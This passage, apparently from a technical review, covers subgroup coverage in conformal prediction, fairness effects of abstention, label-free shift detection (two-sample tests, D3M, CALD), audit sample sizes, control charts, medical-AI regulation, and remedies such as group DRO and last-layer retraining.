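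Zhong and colleagues combined the two methods. They pooled calibration errors from several training runs and set a threshold for each group, with the population's threshold as the minimum. Coverage for patients with the most severe symptoms rose from 83% to 90%, but their intervals became about twice as wide. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands* (2025) also restored coverage in groups of Alzheimer's patients by widening their intervals. Wide intervals reflect the uncertainty in a prediction but may be of little use to a doctor.

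Group-wise thresholds did not help in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, where Rafe and Das (2026) predicted Americans' attitudes to AI from 4,591 survey responses. With one threshold, coverage was 90.5% overall but differed by 13.5 percentage points between the best- and worst-covered of 12 groups defined by race and education. Using a separate threshold for each group widened the gap to 14.7 points. Rafe and Das blame the small size of the calibration groups, the smallest of which had 32 people.

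Much of that gap is probably due to chance, because Rafe and Das measured it between small groups in each of 100 random splits of the data and then averaged the results. When they first averaged each group's coverage over the splits, coverage with one threshold ranged only from 86.7% to 92.3% across groups. Separate thresholds raised coverage for the worst-covered group, Black college graduates, from 86.7% to 92.5%. The study is better evidence that small groups make thresholds unstable than that group-wise calibration is unfair.

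Mondrian prediction also requires groups that don't overlap, but a patient can be a woman, over 80 and a carrier of APOE4 all at once. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, solved this by fitting a threshold that depends on all of a case's group memberships. For a list $\mathcal{G}$ of groups chosen in advance and n calibration cases, they guarantee that

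$$1-\alpha \;\le\; P(\text{covered} \mid X \in G) \;\le\; 1-\alpha + \frac{|\mathcal{G}|}{(n+1)\,P(X \in G)}.$$

With ten groups and 999 calibration cases, the method guarantees at least 90% coverage for a group that makes up 10% of cases, but coverage could be as high as 100%, which would make the intervals needlessly wide. With 9,999 calibration cases, the upper limit falls to 91%. A randomised version gives exactly 90%. The method can also guarantee coverage under any covariate shift in a chosen family, but not under outcome shift.

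*Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) reports that this method's prediction sets were much larger than optimal in practice, partly because the guarantee is stronger. *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) extends the method to overlapping groups that depend on the outcome as well as the inputs, such as women with melanoma. For groups that nobody recorded, *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) proposes a learned transformation of the scores. A subgroup's coverage approaches the target if the transformation makes that subgroup's scores resemble everyone else's and the calibration set is large enough.

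### When the model declines to answer

A system can abstain when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person, instead of giving an interval. This usually raises average accuracy on the cases it still answers. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) found that abstaining can also widen accuracy gaps between groups. They tested five datasets of photographs, X-rays and text in which models rely on misleading features.

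In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another. Raising the confidence threshold until the model answered only half of the questions increased accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group, but from 77% to 95% in the next-worst group. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise hair colour in celebrity photographs, accuracy in the worst group fell as the model abstained more.

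A drop like this happens when a model is confidently wrong. Suppose 1,000 X-rays include 100 from a group in which a feature such as a missing chest drain points to the wrong answer.

| | Large group (900) | Small group (100) | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident predictions | 800, of which 790 are right | 40, of which 10 are right | 840, of which 800 are right |
| Unsure predictions | 100, of which 60 are right | 60, of which 40 are right | 160, of which 100 are right |
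| Accuracy if the model always answers | 94% | 50% | 90% |
| Accuracy if it answers only when confident | 99% | 25% | 95% |

Abstaining halves the overall error rate, but it also halves accuracy in the small group. The model still answers 40 of that group's cases and gets 30 wrong, which will mislead a doctor who trusts its confident answers.

Jones and colleagues also compared each system with a hypothetical one that makes the same numbers of correct and incorrect predictions but spreads them across groups without regard to membership. The real systems did substantially worse on the worst-performing group. The problem largely disappeared for models trained to have similar accuracy in every group. Abstaining improved these models' accuracy in all groups, but training them this way required group labels.

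A system can also abstain far more often for some groups than for others. If a lender had used the income model only on cases that Data-SUITE rated certain, older Black women would often have received no prediction. No prediction may be better than a wrong one, but only if someone then reviews the case properly.

The choice of confidence score affects which groups' cases a system declines to answer. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) studied three pretrained models that match images to text descriptions. They set a single threshold so that each model would answer about 80% of cases. One score was the margin, the gap between the two largest logits. With this score, the share of Waterbirds photographs answered was 13 to 22 percentage points lower in the least-answered group than overall. Swapping the backgrounds changed the margin, so the margin partly measured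 whether bird and background matched.

Using the largest logit instead cut this difference to between 4 and 6 points, though the error rate on answered cases rose by about 2 points. But on NICO++, a dataset of everyday objects in six kinds of surroundings, the largest logit raised the error rate in the worst surroundings by 5 to 7 points, and for one model it reduced the difference in answer rates no more than adding random noise to the margin did. A developer therefore has to test the choice of score on labelled cases from each group.

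Confidence can be even less informative about subtypes that were missing from training. *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026) tested image classifiers on new subtypes of familiar classes. Accuracy fell by 29 to 40 points on three of the four datasets, but confidence fell by 2 to 16 points across all four. Confidence also became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. These subtypes may lie outside the training support, so the figures probably overstate the problem for subtypes that are rare in training rather than absent.

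Abstention rates can also be fairly even across groups. *Knowing When to Defer* (2025) tested models that predict whether school pupils will answer questions correctly. When the models abstained on 20% of predictions, the rate was between 19% and 22% for every gender category, but it rose from 15–18% in the younger year groups to 22–29% in the older ones. The researchers don't consider this rise unfair, because they think older pupils' answers are harder to predict. A school that wanted equal rates would need a separate threshold for each year group.

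## Detecting change from batches of unlabelled data

A hospital that can't tell which single predictions to trust can still test whether this month's patients, as a group, differ from those the model learned from. Suppose 30% of the patients in the training data were over 75, but 45% of a new batch of 200 patients are. None of these patients is unusual, but if the mix of ages hadn't changed, fewer than one in 100,000 batches of this size would include so many older patients. Changes are much harder to detect in small batches. In a batch of 20, chance alone would produce a share of 45% or more about 11% of the time.

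This comparison depends on recorded ages, but two-sample tests can find differences that nobody has recorded, because they compare the inputs themselves. They assume that both batches come from the same distribution, and reject that hypothesis if the batches differ by more than chance would usually produce. Researchers typically accept a false alarm rate of 5%. The detection rate, which statisticians call power, is the share of real changes that a test finds.

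### Three tests

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the similarity of cases within each batch with the similarity of cases from different batches. It needs a kernel, a function k that gives a high value to similar inputs. Let $\bar k_{xx}$ be the average similarity between two different old cases, $\bar k_{yy}$ the average between two different new cases, and $\bar k_{xy}$ the average between an old case and a new one. The usual estimate is

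$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}^2 = \bar k_{xx} + \bar k_{yy} - 2\,\bar k_{xy}.$$

If the average similarity is 0.6 within each batch and 0.5 between them, the result is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. The result is 0 on average when both batches come from the same distribution.

Comparing images pixel by pixel is a poor way to measure similarity, so researchers let a neural network f learn which features to compare. The learned kernel is

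$$k(x,y) = \big[(1-\delta)\,g_a(f(x),f(y)) + \delta\big]\,g_b(x,y),$$

where $g_a$ and $g_b$ are bell-shaped functions of the distance between two inputs, and δ is a small number that keeps some weight on the original images. The test then has four steps:

1. Split each batch into a training part and a test part.
2. Train the network on the training parts to make the MMD as large as possible.
3. Calculate the MMD on the test parts. A network can always find some difference between the images it trained on, so only unseen images count.
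4. Pool the test images, divide them at random into two new batches and recalculate. After many repetitions, reject the hypothesis of no change if the original value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones.

A classifier-based test keeps the same steps but replaces the kernel with an ordinary classifier trained to tell old cases from new ones. The test statistic is the difference between the classifier's average outputs on the two batches. If nothing has changed, no classifier can do better than guessing on unseen cases.

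A classifier trained to tell the old batch from the new one can reveal a change even if it is only slightly more accurate than guessing. With 500 unseen cases from each batch, guessing would reach 55% accuracy less than once in a thousand tries, so 55% is strong evidence of a change. But a classifier with that accuracy is still wrong about 45% of cases, so it is nearly useless for deciding whether any one patient belongs to the new batch.

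Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests compare the outputs of the model that the hospital already uses. For each class c, let $F_c(s)$ be the share of a batch to which the model gives a probability of at most s for that class. The statistic is the largest gap between the old and new curves:

$$t_c = \max_s \big|F_c^{\text{old}}(s) - F_c^{\text{new}}(s)\big|.$$

A model with five classes needs five tests, so the Bonferroni correction sets the significance level of each test at 1%. With 500 cases per batch, the tests then detect a change only if the gap for at least one class exceeds about 0.10. These tests need no training on new data, but they can find only changes that affect the model's outputs.

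None of the three tests uses outcomes, so they share the blind spot of single-case detectors for concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged.

### The tests on retinal photographs

Koch and colleagues found that ODIN flagged only 4% of familiar images of the digit five, then tried the kernel test and the Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on batches. They made fives, or slides from one Camelyon17 hospital, up to 100 times as common as before. They report that the kernel test detected these changes reliably. They left out the classifier-based test because earlier work on simpler data had found it weaker.

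A larger study, *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* (Koch, Baumgartner and Berens, 2024), found the opposite ranking. It used 130,486 retinal photographs of 31,805 patients, collected in California. The researchers trained a network to grade diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, from 0 (healthy) to 4. The network graded 87% of test images correctly, but its sensitivity for disease of grade 2 or above, which calls for a referral, was only 0.66. The researchers say it would need recalibrating before use.

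Sensitivity ranged from 0.50 for Native American patients to 0.79 for Indian patients. The lowest figure is uncertain because the published results imply that only about 45 of the 261 test images from Native American patients showed referable disease. Sensitivity was also low (0.54) for white patients, who supplied 2,977 test images, so small sample size can't explain the whole gap.

The researchers then simulated changes by filling the new batch entirely with one subgroup. The table gives detection rates for the classifier-based test after training on 1,000 images.

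| New batch contains only | Share of original data | 50 test images | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with other eye diseases | 10% | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Images of the lowest acceptable quality | 40% | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Women | 60% | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.04 |

With 500 training images and 500 test images from each batch, the classifier detected the changes in image quality and eye disease every time. The kernel test with 500 test images detected the change in quality only 42% of the time. A change to images from women only was much harder to detect, because human experts can't tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph. The classifier needed 30,000 training images to detect that change 79% of the time.

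An out-of-distribution change was far easier to detect. When the new batch contained images too poor in quality to interpret, which the original data lacked, 100 training and 50 test images from each batch were enough.

Batches drawn only from a common group were harder to detect than batches drawn only from a rare one. Perfect detection of a batch of white patients, who made up 11% of the original data, took 100 training images. Nearly perfect detection of a batch of Latin American patients, who made up 70%, took about 2,000, and the other two tests missed this batch.

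Real changes will usually take more data to detect than these, because a hospital's patients rarely all come from one subgroup. Halving the change in a subgroup's share also halves the difference in the classifier's average output, so the test needs about four times as many images to be equally reliable. Switching to a small four-layer network as the classifier reduced the detection rate for the change in quality from 1.00 to 0.18 at 500 test images, so a hospital that detects no change may have used too weak a classifier.

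### A detected change may do no harm

How easily a test detects a change has little to do with how much harm the change causes. In the retinal data, the change in eye disease was the easiest of the three in the table to detect. After that change, the model would have missed a smaller share of referable disease, because its sensitivity was 0.82 for patients with other eye diseases and 0.58 for those without. However, it would have raised false alarms for 4% of patients without referable disease instead of 2%. The change to women only was almost undetectable and hardly mattered, since sensitivity was 0.66 for both women and men. A batch of white patients was easy to detect and would have been a real problem.

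Koch and colleagues accept that a change need not reduce performance, and treat an alarm as a reason to investigate. But investigating takes time, and a hospital that tests every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes. With enough data, it will also get true alarms about changes too small to matter.

### D3M: disagreement among plausible models

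A more useful monitor would raise an alarm only when a change makes the model less accurate. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, propose one called D3M. The idea is that many different models could fit the training data about equally well. They tend to agree on cases where the training data settle the answer, and to disagree elsewhere. D3M works as follows:

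1. Train a network whose last layer gives a distribution of possible logits for each case. The average prediction is the one the hospital uses.
2. Take a batch of m familiar cases that the network has not trained on. Draw 5,000 alternative sets of predictions and record the share of cases on which each set differs from the average prediction. Keep the largest share:

$$\phi = \max_k \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_i^{(k)} \neq \bar{y}_i\big].$$

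3. Repeat this for 1,000 familiar batches to learn how large φ normally is.
4. Calculate φ for each new batch and raise an alarm if it is above, say, the 95th percentile of the familiar values.

The hospital doesn't have to keep the training data to use the monitor, which helps with privacy, and it doesn't have to retrain anything once the monitor is running.

In practice, the alternative models agreed with the average too often to be informative, so D3M samples each label from an alternative model's probabilities. A model that is 70% confident in an answer then gives a different one about 30% of the time, even if every alternative model has the same probabilities. The score therefore partly measures average confidence.

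The theory covers an idealised two-class version of D3M. It assumes that the relation between input and outcome stays the same, that the true rule is among the candidate models, and that the deployed model is accurate on familiar data. Under these assumptions, the true rule is itself a plausible model, so if the deployed model starts making more errors, at least one plausible model must disagree with it more than before. If the deployed model is inaccurate to begin with, plausible models may already disagree so widely on familiar cases that D3M misses a harmful change, however large the batch.

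The reverse claim, that more disagreement means more errors, is weaker because the deployed model may still be right about the new cases while the alternatives are wrong. The paper's proof requires disagreement to rise by at least 2(κ + ε), where ε is the deployed model's error and κ limits how much the probability of any event can differ between the old and new inputs. But "the two models disagree" is such an event, so its probability can't rise by more than κ. No real change can therefore meet the condition, and the support for D3M has to come from experiments.

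The most relevant experiments predicted death within 14 days from the records of more than 200,000 patients at seven hospitals, with about 900 features per patient. A model trained on patients from before 2018 lost little or no performance in later half-years up to 2021. D3M raised few alarms over that period, fewer than the tests it was compared with. This supports the claim that D3M ignores harmless changes, but only if harm is judged by average performance. In a study of seven Toronto hospitals, Subasri and colleagues found large falls in AUC within some groups of patients after changes in blood testing.

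The researchers also trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and mixed growing shares of patients over 85 into the test data. The model's performance fell, and D3M and all the other methods detected the change. The training data included no patients over 85, so this was an out-of-distribution change, and we can learn little from it about weak regions inside the support.

D3M is erratic on small batches. On heart disease records from different hospitals, it had an average detection rate of 0.69 with batches of 50 patients, with a standard deviation of 0.33 between training runs. A classifier-based two-sample test reached 0.98. D3M reached 0.99 with 200 patients. These averages include only runs in which D3M raised false alarms on fewer than 10% of familiar batches, a check that a hospital could also make before using D3M.

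### Newer monitors and their blind spots

In November 2026, the lead developer of D3M and others published a successor called CALD for tabular foundation models such as TabPFN. CALD briefly retrains the final part of the model instead of drawing alternative models. It trains the model to predict the labels of a small "anchor" set of familiar cases while contradicting the model's own predictions on the new batch. If the new cases resemble the anchors, these aims conflict and the loss on the anchors stays high. If they don't, the model can achieve both, so CALD raises an alarm when the anchor loss is unusually low.

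*When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström et al., 2026) tested CALD on 14 datasets. CALD detected harmful shifts at least as well as 15 other methods, and had the best balance between detecting harmful shifts and ignoring harmless ones. If the alarm threshold is set at level α using K familiar batches, the false alarm rate is at most α + 1/(K + 1), which is 6% for α = 5% and K = 99. That guarantee doesn't cover the main comparison, because the researchers chose the learning rates using data from known shifts.

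Their proof that the anchor loss falls after a shift applies only when the new data are very unlike the old. This condition failed on all ten datasets where they checked it, although the conflict between the two aims still weakened after the shift on nine of them. If the cases in a weak region closely resemble the anchors, the conflict would remain, so CALD would probably miss that region.

A model's confidence can also stop changing while its errors keep rising. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) followed a model trained on January Telegram data and compared its average lack of confidence (one minus its highest class probability) with its true error.

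| | January | February | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lack of confidence | 0.212 | 0.232 | 0.247 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| True error | 0.134 | 0.240 | 0.275 | 0.309 | 0.346 |

The model was underconfident in January and far too confident by May. Between March and May, its error rose by seven points while its confidence hardly changed. On Reddit data from 2019 to 2023, lack of confidence rose only from 0.241 to 0.268 while error rose from 0.153 to 0.345. Confidence ranked the years in nearly the right order but greatly understated how much worse the model had become. D3M's score partly measures confidence, so it may have the same weakness.

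Adding a second model doesn't necessarily help. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), which covers systems for risk decisions, points out that two models trained on the same biased data can make the same errors, so their disagreement stays low. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) recommends combining several signals for this reason. That helps when the signals miss different kinds of change, but if only the outcomes change, no combination of them reveals it.

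### How many labels an audit needs

Only labelled cases can show how accurate a model is now. To estimate an accuracy p to within a margin d, with 95% confidence, an auditor needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.85 \times 0.15}{0.03^2} \approx 544$$

cases if the accuracy is around 85% and the margin is 3 points. That is 544 cases from each group of interest. If a group makes up 5% of patients, a random sample has to include about 10,900 patients to contain that many of them. Accepting a margin of 6 points cuts both numbers to a quarter.

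Measuring sensitivity takes more patients, because only those with the disease count. If a tenth of the group has the disease, finding 544 patients with it takes about 5,440 members of the group, or 109,000 patients chosen at random.

If the records show who belongs to the group, an auditor can use targeted sampling and label 544 cases from the group and 544 from everyone else, or 1,088 in total instead of 10,900. Overall accuracy is 0.05 times the group's accuracy plus 0.95 times the accuracy for everyone else, and its margin of error is still just under 3 points.

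If nobody recorded which group each case belongs to, the auditor can label more of the cases that look suspicious, such as those where the model has low confidence or those that a classifier most easily identifies as new. The sample must still include some ordinary-looking cases, because a model can be confidently wrong. To correct for the uneven sampling, the auditor weights each error found by one divided by that case's chance of selection.

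For example, suppose a hospital labels all 100 suspicious cases in a batch of 1,000 and a random tenth of the other 900. It finds 30 errors among the suspicious cases and 5 among the 90 others. Those 5 errors represent about 50 in the full 900, so the estimated error rate is 80 in 1,000, or 8%. Dividing the 35 errors by the 190 labelled cases would give 18%.

### Control charts

An audit measures accuracy once. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (Feng, Phillips and colleagues, 2022) recommends tracking it over time with control charts, which factories have long used to monitor production. A control chart plots a statistic at successive times and marks the limits of its normal range.

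The simplest control chart, the Shewhart chart, tests each point separately. Suppose a model normally has a 10% error rate and a hospital labels 100 cases a week. The weekly error rate has a standard error of 3 points, so a limit three standard errors above normal is 19%. If the true error rate rises to 14%, the weekly rate exceeds the limit only about 6% of the time, and the hospital will wait around four months on average for an alarm.

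A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small lasting changes sooner because it adds up the excess from week to week:

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu - k\big).$$

Here $x_t$ is this week's error rate, μ is the normal rate and k is an allowance for chance. If k is 2 points and the alarm threshold is 12, the sum grows by an average of 2 points a week after the rise, and the alarm comes after about seven weeks. In this example, either chart would give a false alarm less than once every five years on average. Running a chart for each of 20 groups would multiply the false alarms, and each group would have fewer labelled cases.

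A rise in the error rate doesn't show whether the patients or the outcomes have changed. Feng and colleagues propose comparing the original model with one refitted to recent data, because a systematic difference between the two models suggests outcome shift. In their simulation of a model that forecasts blood pressure, the relation between inputs and outcome changed at the 30th patient, and the chart raised an alarm at the 35th. The simulated change was large, so the example is more useful as an illustration of the method than as a test of its performance.

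When outcomes take a long time to arrive, a hospital can monitor an earlier one. A model that predicts 30-day survival should also be fairly good at predicting 5-day survival, so a sudden drop in its 5-day performance is a useful warning. Correcting for treatment prompted by the model is harder. The cleanest solution is to hide the predictions from doctors for randomly selected patients, but Feng and colleagues note that this raises ethical questions.

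### What the law requires

In the United States, the central duty after release is to report incidents. Under rules dating from December 1995, manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again, usually within 30 days. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, argue that this system suits hardware better than AI. A model that does worse for one group, or whose patients have changed, hasn't malfunctioned in any obvious sense. They found 943 reports linked to the 823 AI devices they studied from 2010 to 2023, and fewer than five devices accounted for over 98% of them. None of the reports gave the location of the event, so nobody could use them to compare sites.

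The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets manufacturers submit a plan for future updates. In the plan, the manufacturer states which parts of a model may change, how it will test each change and how monitoring will feed into updates (Ardic and Dinc, 2026, *AI-enabled cardiovascular devices*). Under the FDA's non-binding 2021 principles for machine learning, datasets should represent the intended patients.

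The European Union's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to run a surveillance system throughout a device's life, investigate problems and correct them. Koch and colleagues argue that manufacturers could use two-sample tests to meet this duty, though the regulation does not prescribe them.

The EU's AI Act, published in July 2024, adds rules on data for high-risk systems. Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and to reflect the setting where people will use the system. Article 13 requires instructions to state, where appropriate, how well the system performs for specific groups. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use.

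Most of these duties are not yet in force because the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems in 2026. According to the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Medical devices are in the second group, but Wery (2026) reports in *IA : que prévoit l’accord sur la simplification du règlement sur l'intelligence artificielle ?* that the 2026 deal also aimed to remove double regulation, so the AI Act may add less for them than its original text suggests.

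Delays in writing technical standards were one reason for the postponement. By October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers quality management. Developers therefore still have no harmonised standard for deciding when data are "sufficiently representative".

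## What reduces the gaps

Once an audit or alarm locates a weak region, developers have to decide how to repair the model. A repair that works for one cause of the weakness may do nothing for another.

| Cause of the gap | Remedy | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Too few examples of a group | Collect more | Some groups gain nothing from it |
| A group follows a different rule that the inputs don't reveal | Record the missing input | Someone has to know what is missing |
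| Poor labels | Have experts relabel cases | Expert time |
| The model relies on a feature that only accompanies the outcome | Reweighting, group DRO or last-layer retraining | Usually needs some group labels |
| The outcome is more or less common than in training | Local recalibration | Doesn't improve the ranking of cases |
| Outcomes for the same inputs have changed | Retraining on new labelled cases | Outcomes take time to arrive |

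### More data or better inputs

*Representation Matters* (2021) works out how to divide a fixed budget of training cases between groups that are equally hard to learn. Suppose group g makes up a share $\gamma_g$ of the population, and the part of its error that depends on its own n examples shrinks in proportion to $n^{-p}$. The lowest average error then comes from giving the group a share

$$\alpha_g = \frac{\gamma_g^{1/(p+1)}}{\sum_h \gamma_h^{1/(p+1)}}$$

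of the training data. With p = 1 and two groups, a group that makes up 5% of the population should supply 19% of the training cases. Even a developer who cares only about average error should therefore oversample small groups.

Groups vary in how much they gain from being represented in the fine-tuning data. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, fine-tuned classifiers on datasets of a fixed size while varying one group's share from 0% to 100%. A chest X-ray model was equally accurate on older patients whether or not its fine-tuning data included any. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when its fine-tuning data included none from that source.

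The distance between groups in the pretrained model's features was a better guide to whether a group would gain than its rarity or initial accuracy, neither of which predicted this reliably. If two groups with the same label have nearly the same features, any final layer built on those features treats them nearly alike, so changing their shares makes little difference.

Groups of equal size aren't always the best target. *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed a simple theoretical model with four groups. Balanced training data gave an average accuracy across the groups of 92.1%, but a tenth of the 117,649 mixtures tested reached at least 91.8%.

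The paper also tested oversampling on synthetic bird photographs. Oversampling the small groups until all groups were equal in size barely changed worst-group accuracy, which went from 37.6% to 36.6%. Oversampling towards a mixture suggested by the paper's theory raised it to 54.1%. The starting point was chosen to be one where the theory predicted a large advantage, so gains elsewhere will probably be smaller. The undersampling results contain an error, because the worst group's accuracy is higher than the average across groups.

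More data of the same kind can't help when the inputs don't show which rule applies. The remedy then is to record the missing input, such as group membership in the two-threshold example or the ability to speak English in the move from California to Puerto Rico. Finding the right input can be difficult. Zeng and colleagues gave a model Wikipedia's description of each American state's economy. After fine-tuning, the descriptions improved predictions of health insurance by 1.4 points on average but worsened predictions of who had moved house.

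### Group DRO

The simplest form of reweighting gives each case a weight of one divided by its group's share of the data, so that every group counts equally in training. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) instead changes the weights during training, depending on which groups the model is currently doing badly on. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, adapted it to large neural networks. If $L_g(\theta)$ is the average loss in group g for a model with parameters θ, the objective is

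$$\min_\theta \max_g L_g(\theta) = \min_\theta \max_q \sum_g q_g L_g(\theta),$$

where the weights $q_g$ can't be negative and add up to 1. The two forms are equal because the weighted sum is largest when all the weight is on the worst group. Training alternates between updating the weights and updating the model:

$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_h q_h\,e^{\eta L_h}}, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta_\theta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta).$$

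Suppose two groups start with equal weights of 0.5, and η is 0.5. The large group's loss is 0.2 and the small group's is 1.0. The first update multiplies the weights by $e^{0.1} = 1.105$ and $e^{0.5} = 1.649$, which gives 0.553 and 0.824. Dividing by their sum gives 0.40 and 0.60. The model then takes a step in which the small group counts for 60% of the loss, however few cases it has. Suppose this step changes the losses to 0.3 and 0.7.

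| | Loss, large group | Loss, small group | New weight, large group | New weight, small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First update | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Second update | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.35 | 0.65 |

The weights change less the second time because the losses are closer together. They stop changing when the losses are equal, and shift back toward the large group if its loss becomes the higher one. In practice η is much smaller, so the weights change slowly.

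Group DRO can fail when a network is large enough to fit every training case. All the training losses are then close to zero, so giving a small group more weight has little effect, even if the network does badly on new cases from that group. On the CelebA photographs, worst-group accuracy was 41.1% with both standard training and group DRO. Sagawa and colleagues therefore prevented a perfect fit by penalising large parameters or stopping training early. With a strong penalty, group DRO reached 86.7%.

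The next table gives their results after tuning each method. Reweighting here means drawing equally from every group.

| Dataset | Standard training: average / worst group | Reweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

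Reweighting accounted for most of the improvement on the two image datasets, but on MultiNLI it performed worse than standard training. The model there seems to have fit the rare group at the expense of the others.

Overfitting to small groups remained a problem. In one Waterbirds model trained with group DRO, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test images than on training images for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. To give small groups more weight, Sagawa and colleagues added $C/\sqrt{n_g}$ to each group's loss, where $n_g$ is the number of training cases in the group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. When C was too large, accuracy improved on the small groups but fell on the large ones.

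Group DRO also assumes that losses are comparable between groups. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) found in *CTC-DRO* that this assumption fails in speech recognition, where longer recordings have higher losses. Spanish had many long recordings, so group DRO gave it extra weight even though it was among the best-recognised languages. If the losses in the example above stayed at 0.2 and 1.0 however the model was trained, the second group would have 98% of the weight after ten updates.

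The fix divides each loss in the weight update by $q_g + \alpha$, so a group that already has a large weight gains less. With α = 0.1, the same two groups would settle at weights of 0.1 and 0.9. Combined with length-matched batches, this reduced the worst language's error by up to 47.1%. *STaR-DRO* (2026) divides each group's loss by the current average so that high losses early in training don't dominate later updates.

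### Retraining only the last layer

A network's last layer combines its features into a prediction. In last-layer retraining, developers train the network normally, then freeze all the other layers and refit this one on held-out data. The best-known version, deep feature reweighting (DFR), uses held-out data with equal numbers from each group. If a pneumothorax model has learned to recognize both collapsed lungs and chest drains, a new last layer could give the drains less weight.

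Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* that retraining the last layer on held-out data sharply raised worst-group accuracy when the groups were better balanced than in the training data, but brought no improvement when the mix was the same. Earlier work had found that retraining helped even with unbalanced held-out data. To explain this, they first suspected that fresh data corrected a distortion in how the network represents its training cases, but their experiments didn't support that.

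Some versions improve the balance without group labels. Automatic feature reweighting gives each held-out case a weight proportional to $e^{-\gamma \hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is the probability that the original model gave to the correct label. With γ = 4, a case with a probability of 10% counts about 25 times as much as one from the same class with 90%. This gives more weight to small groups if the model does badly on them. But it also gives more weight to mislabelled cases, so it is risky when poor labels caused the gap.

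### The 2023 benchmark

Yang and colleagues, who defined the four types of sub-population shift, tested 20 methods on their 12 datasets. In the hardest setting, group labels were unavailable, so methods that need them used class labels instead. Average worst-group accuracy was 59.9% with standard training, 64.5% with group DRO and 66.2% with DFR.

The gains were mainly on datasets with spurious correlations or class imbalance. On CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 41.7% to 75.8%. On MIMIC-CXR, where the main problem is that some patient groups are rare, it lowered accuracy from 68.6% to 67.1%. To find out why, Yang and colleagues balanced the data either when training the features or when training the final classifier. The figures are changes in worst-group accuracy relative to standard training.

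| Part trained on balanced data | Spurious correlation | Attribute imbalance | Class imbalance | Attribute generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Features | −0.3 | +1.1 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Final classifier | +8.1 | 0.0 | +11.9 | −0.4 |

Standard features seem good enough for spurious correlations and class imbalance, and only how the model uses them needs correcting. When an attribute is rare, the features themselves need improving, but improving them helped only a little. Nothing helped when an attribute was missing from training.

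When developers choose between trained models, picking the one with the highest average accuracy can leave a large gap. On six representative datasets, this gave worst-group accuracy 15 points below that of the best possible choice. Choosing by accuracy on the worst class reduced the shortfall to 1.8 points and needed no group labels. This method makes sense if a group's errors fall mostly in one class, as missed pneumothoraces do, but it would be less useful if they are spread evenly over the classes.

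Many later methods that avoid group labels in training still use them to choose a model. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) acknowledges that every method it compares uses group labels this way, and *ProME* also relies on a validation set with group labels.

### Newer models

Large pretrained models for tabular data have not closed the gaps by themselves. Kim and colleagues tested several on five standard datasets, defining each group by an attribute and a label. Average worst-group accuracy was 47.9% for TabPFN-3 and 49.3% for the newer TabPFN-3.5, not much above the 46.0% for XGBoost, an older method based on decision trees.

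DR-TFM, the proposed remedy, needs no group labels, even for choosing a model. It clusters the training cases within each class, treats the clusters as groups, and applies group DRO to 0.016% of the model's parameters, which control how much each labelled training case influences a prediction. For TabPFN-3, this raised average worst-group accuracy to 72.6%, compared with 48.0% after ordinary fine-tuning.

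Average accuracy across groups rose too, from 73.8% to 79.3%. But this average weights groups equally, so accuracy on the original mix of cases could still have fallen. Part of the gain may also come from predicting the rarer label more often, since each group contains only one label.

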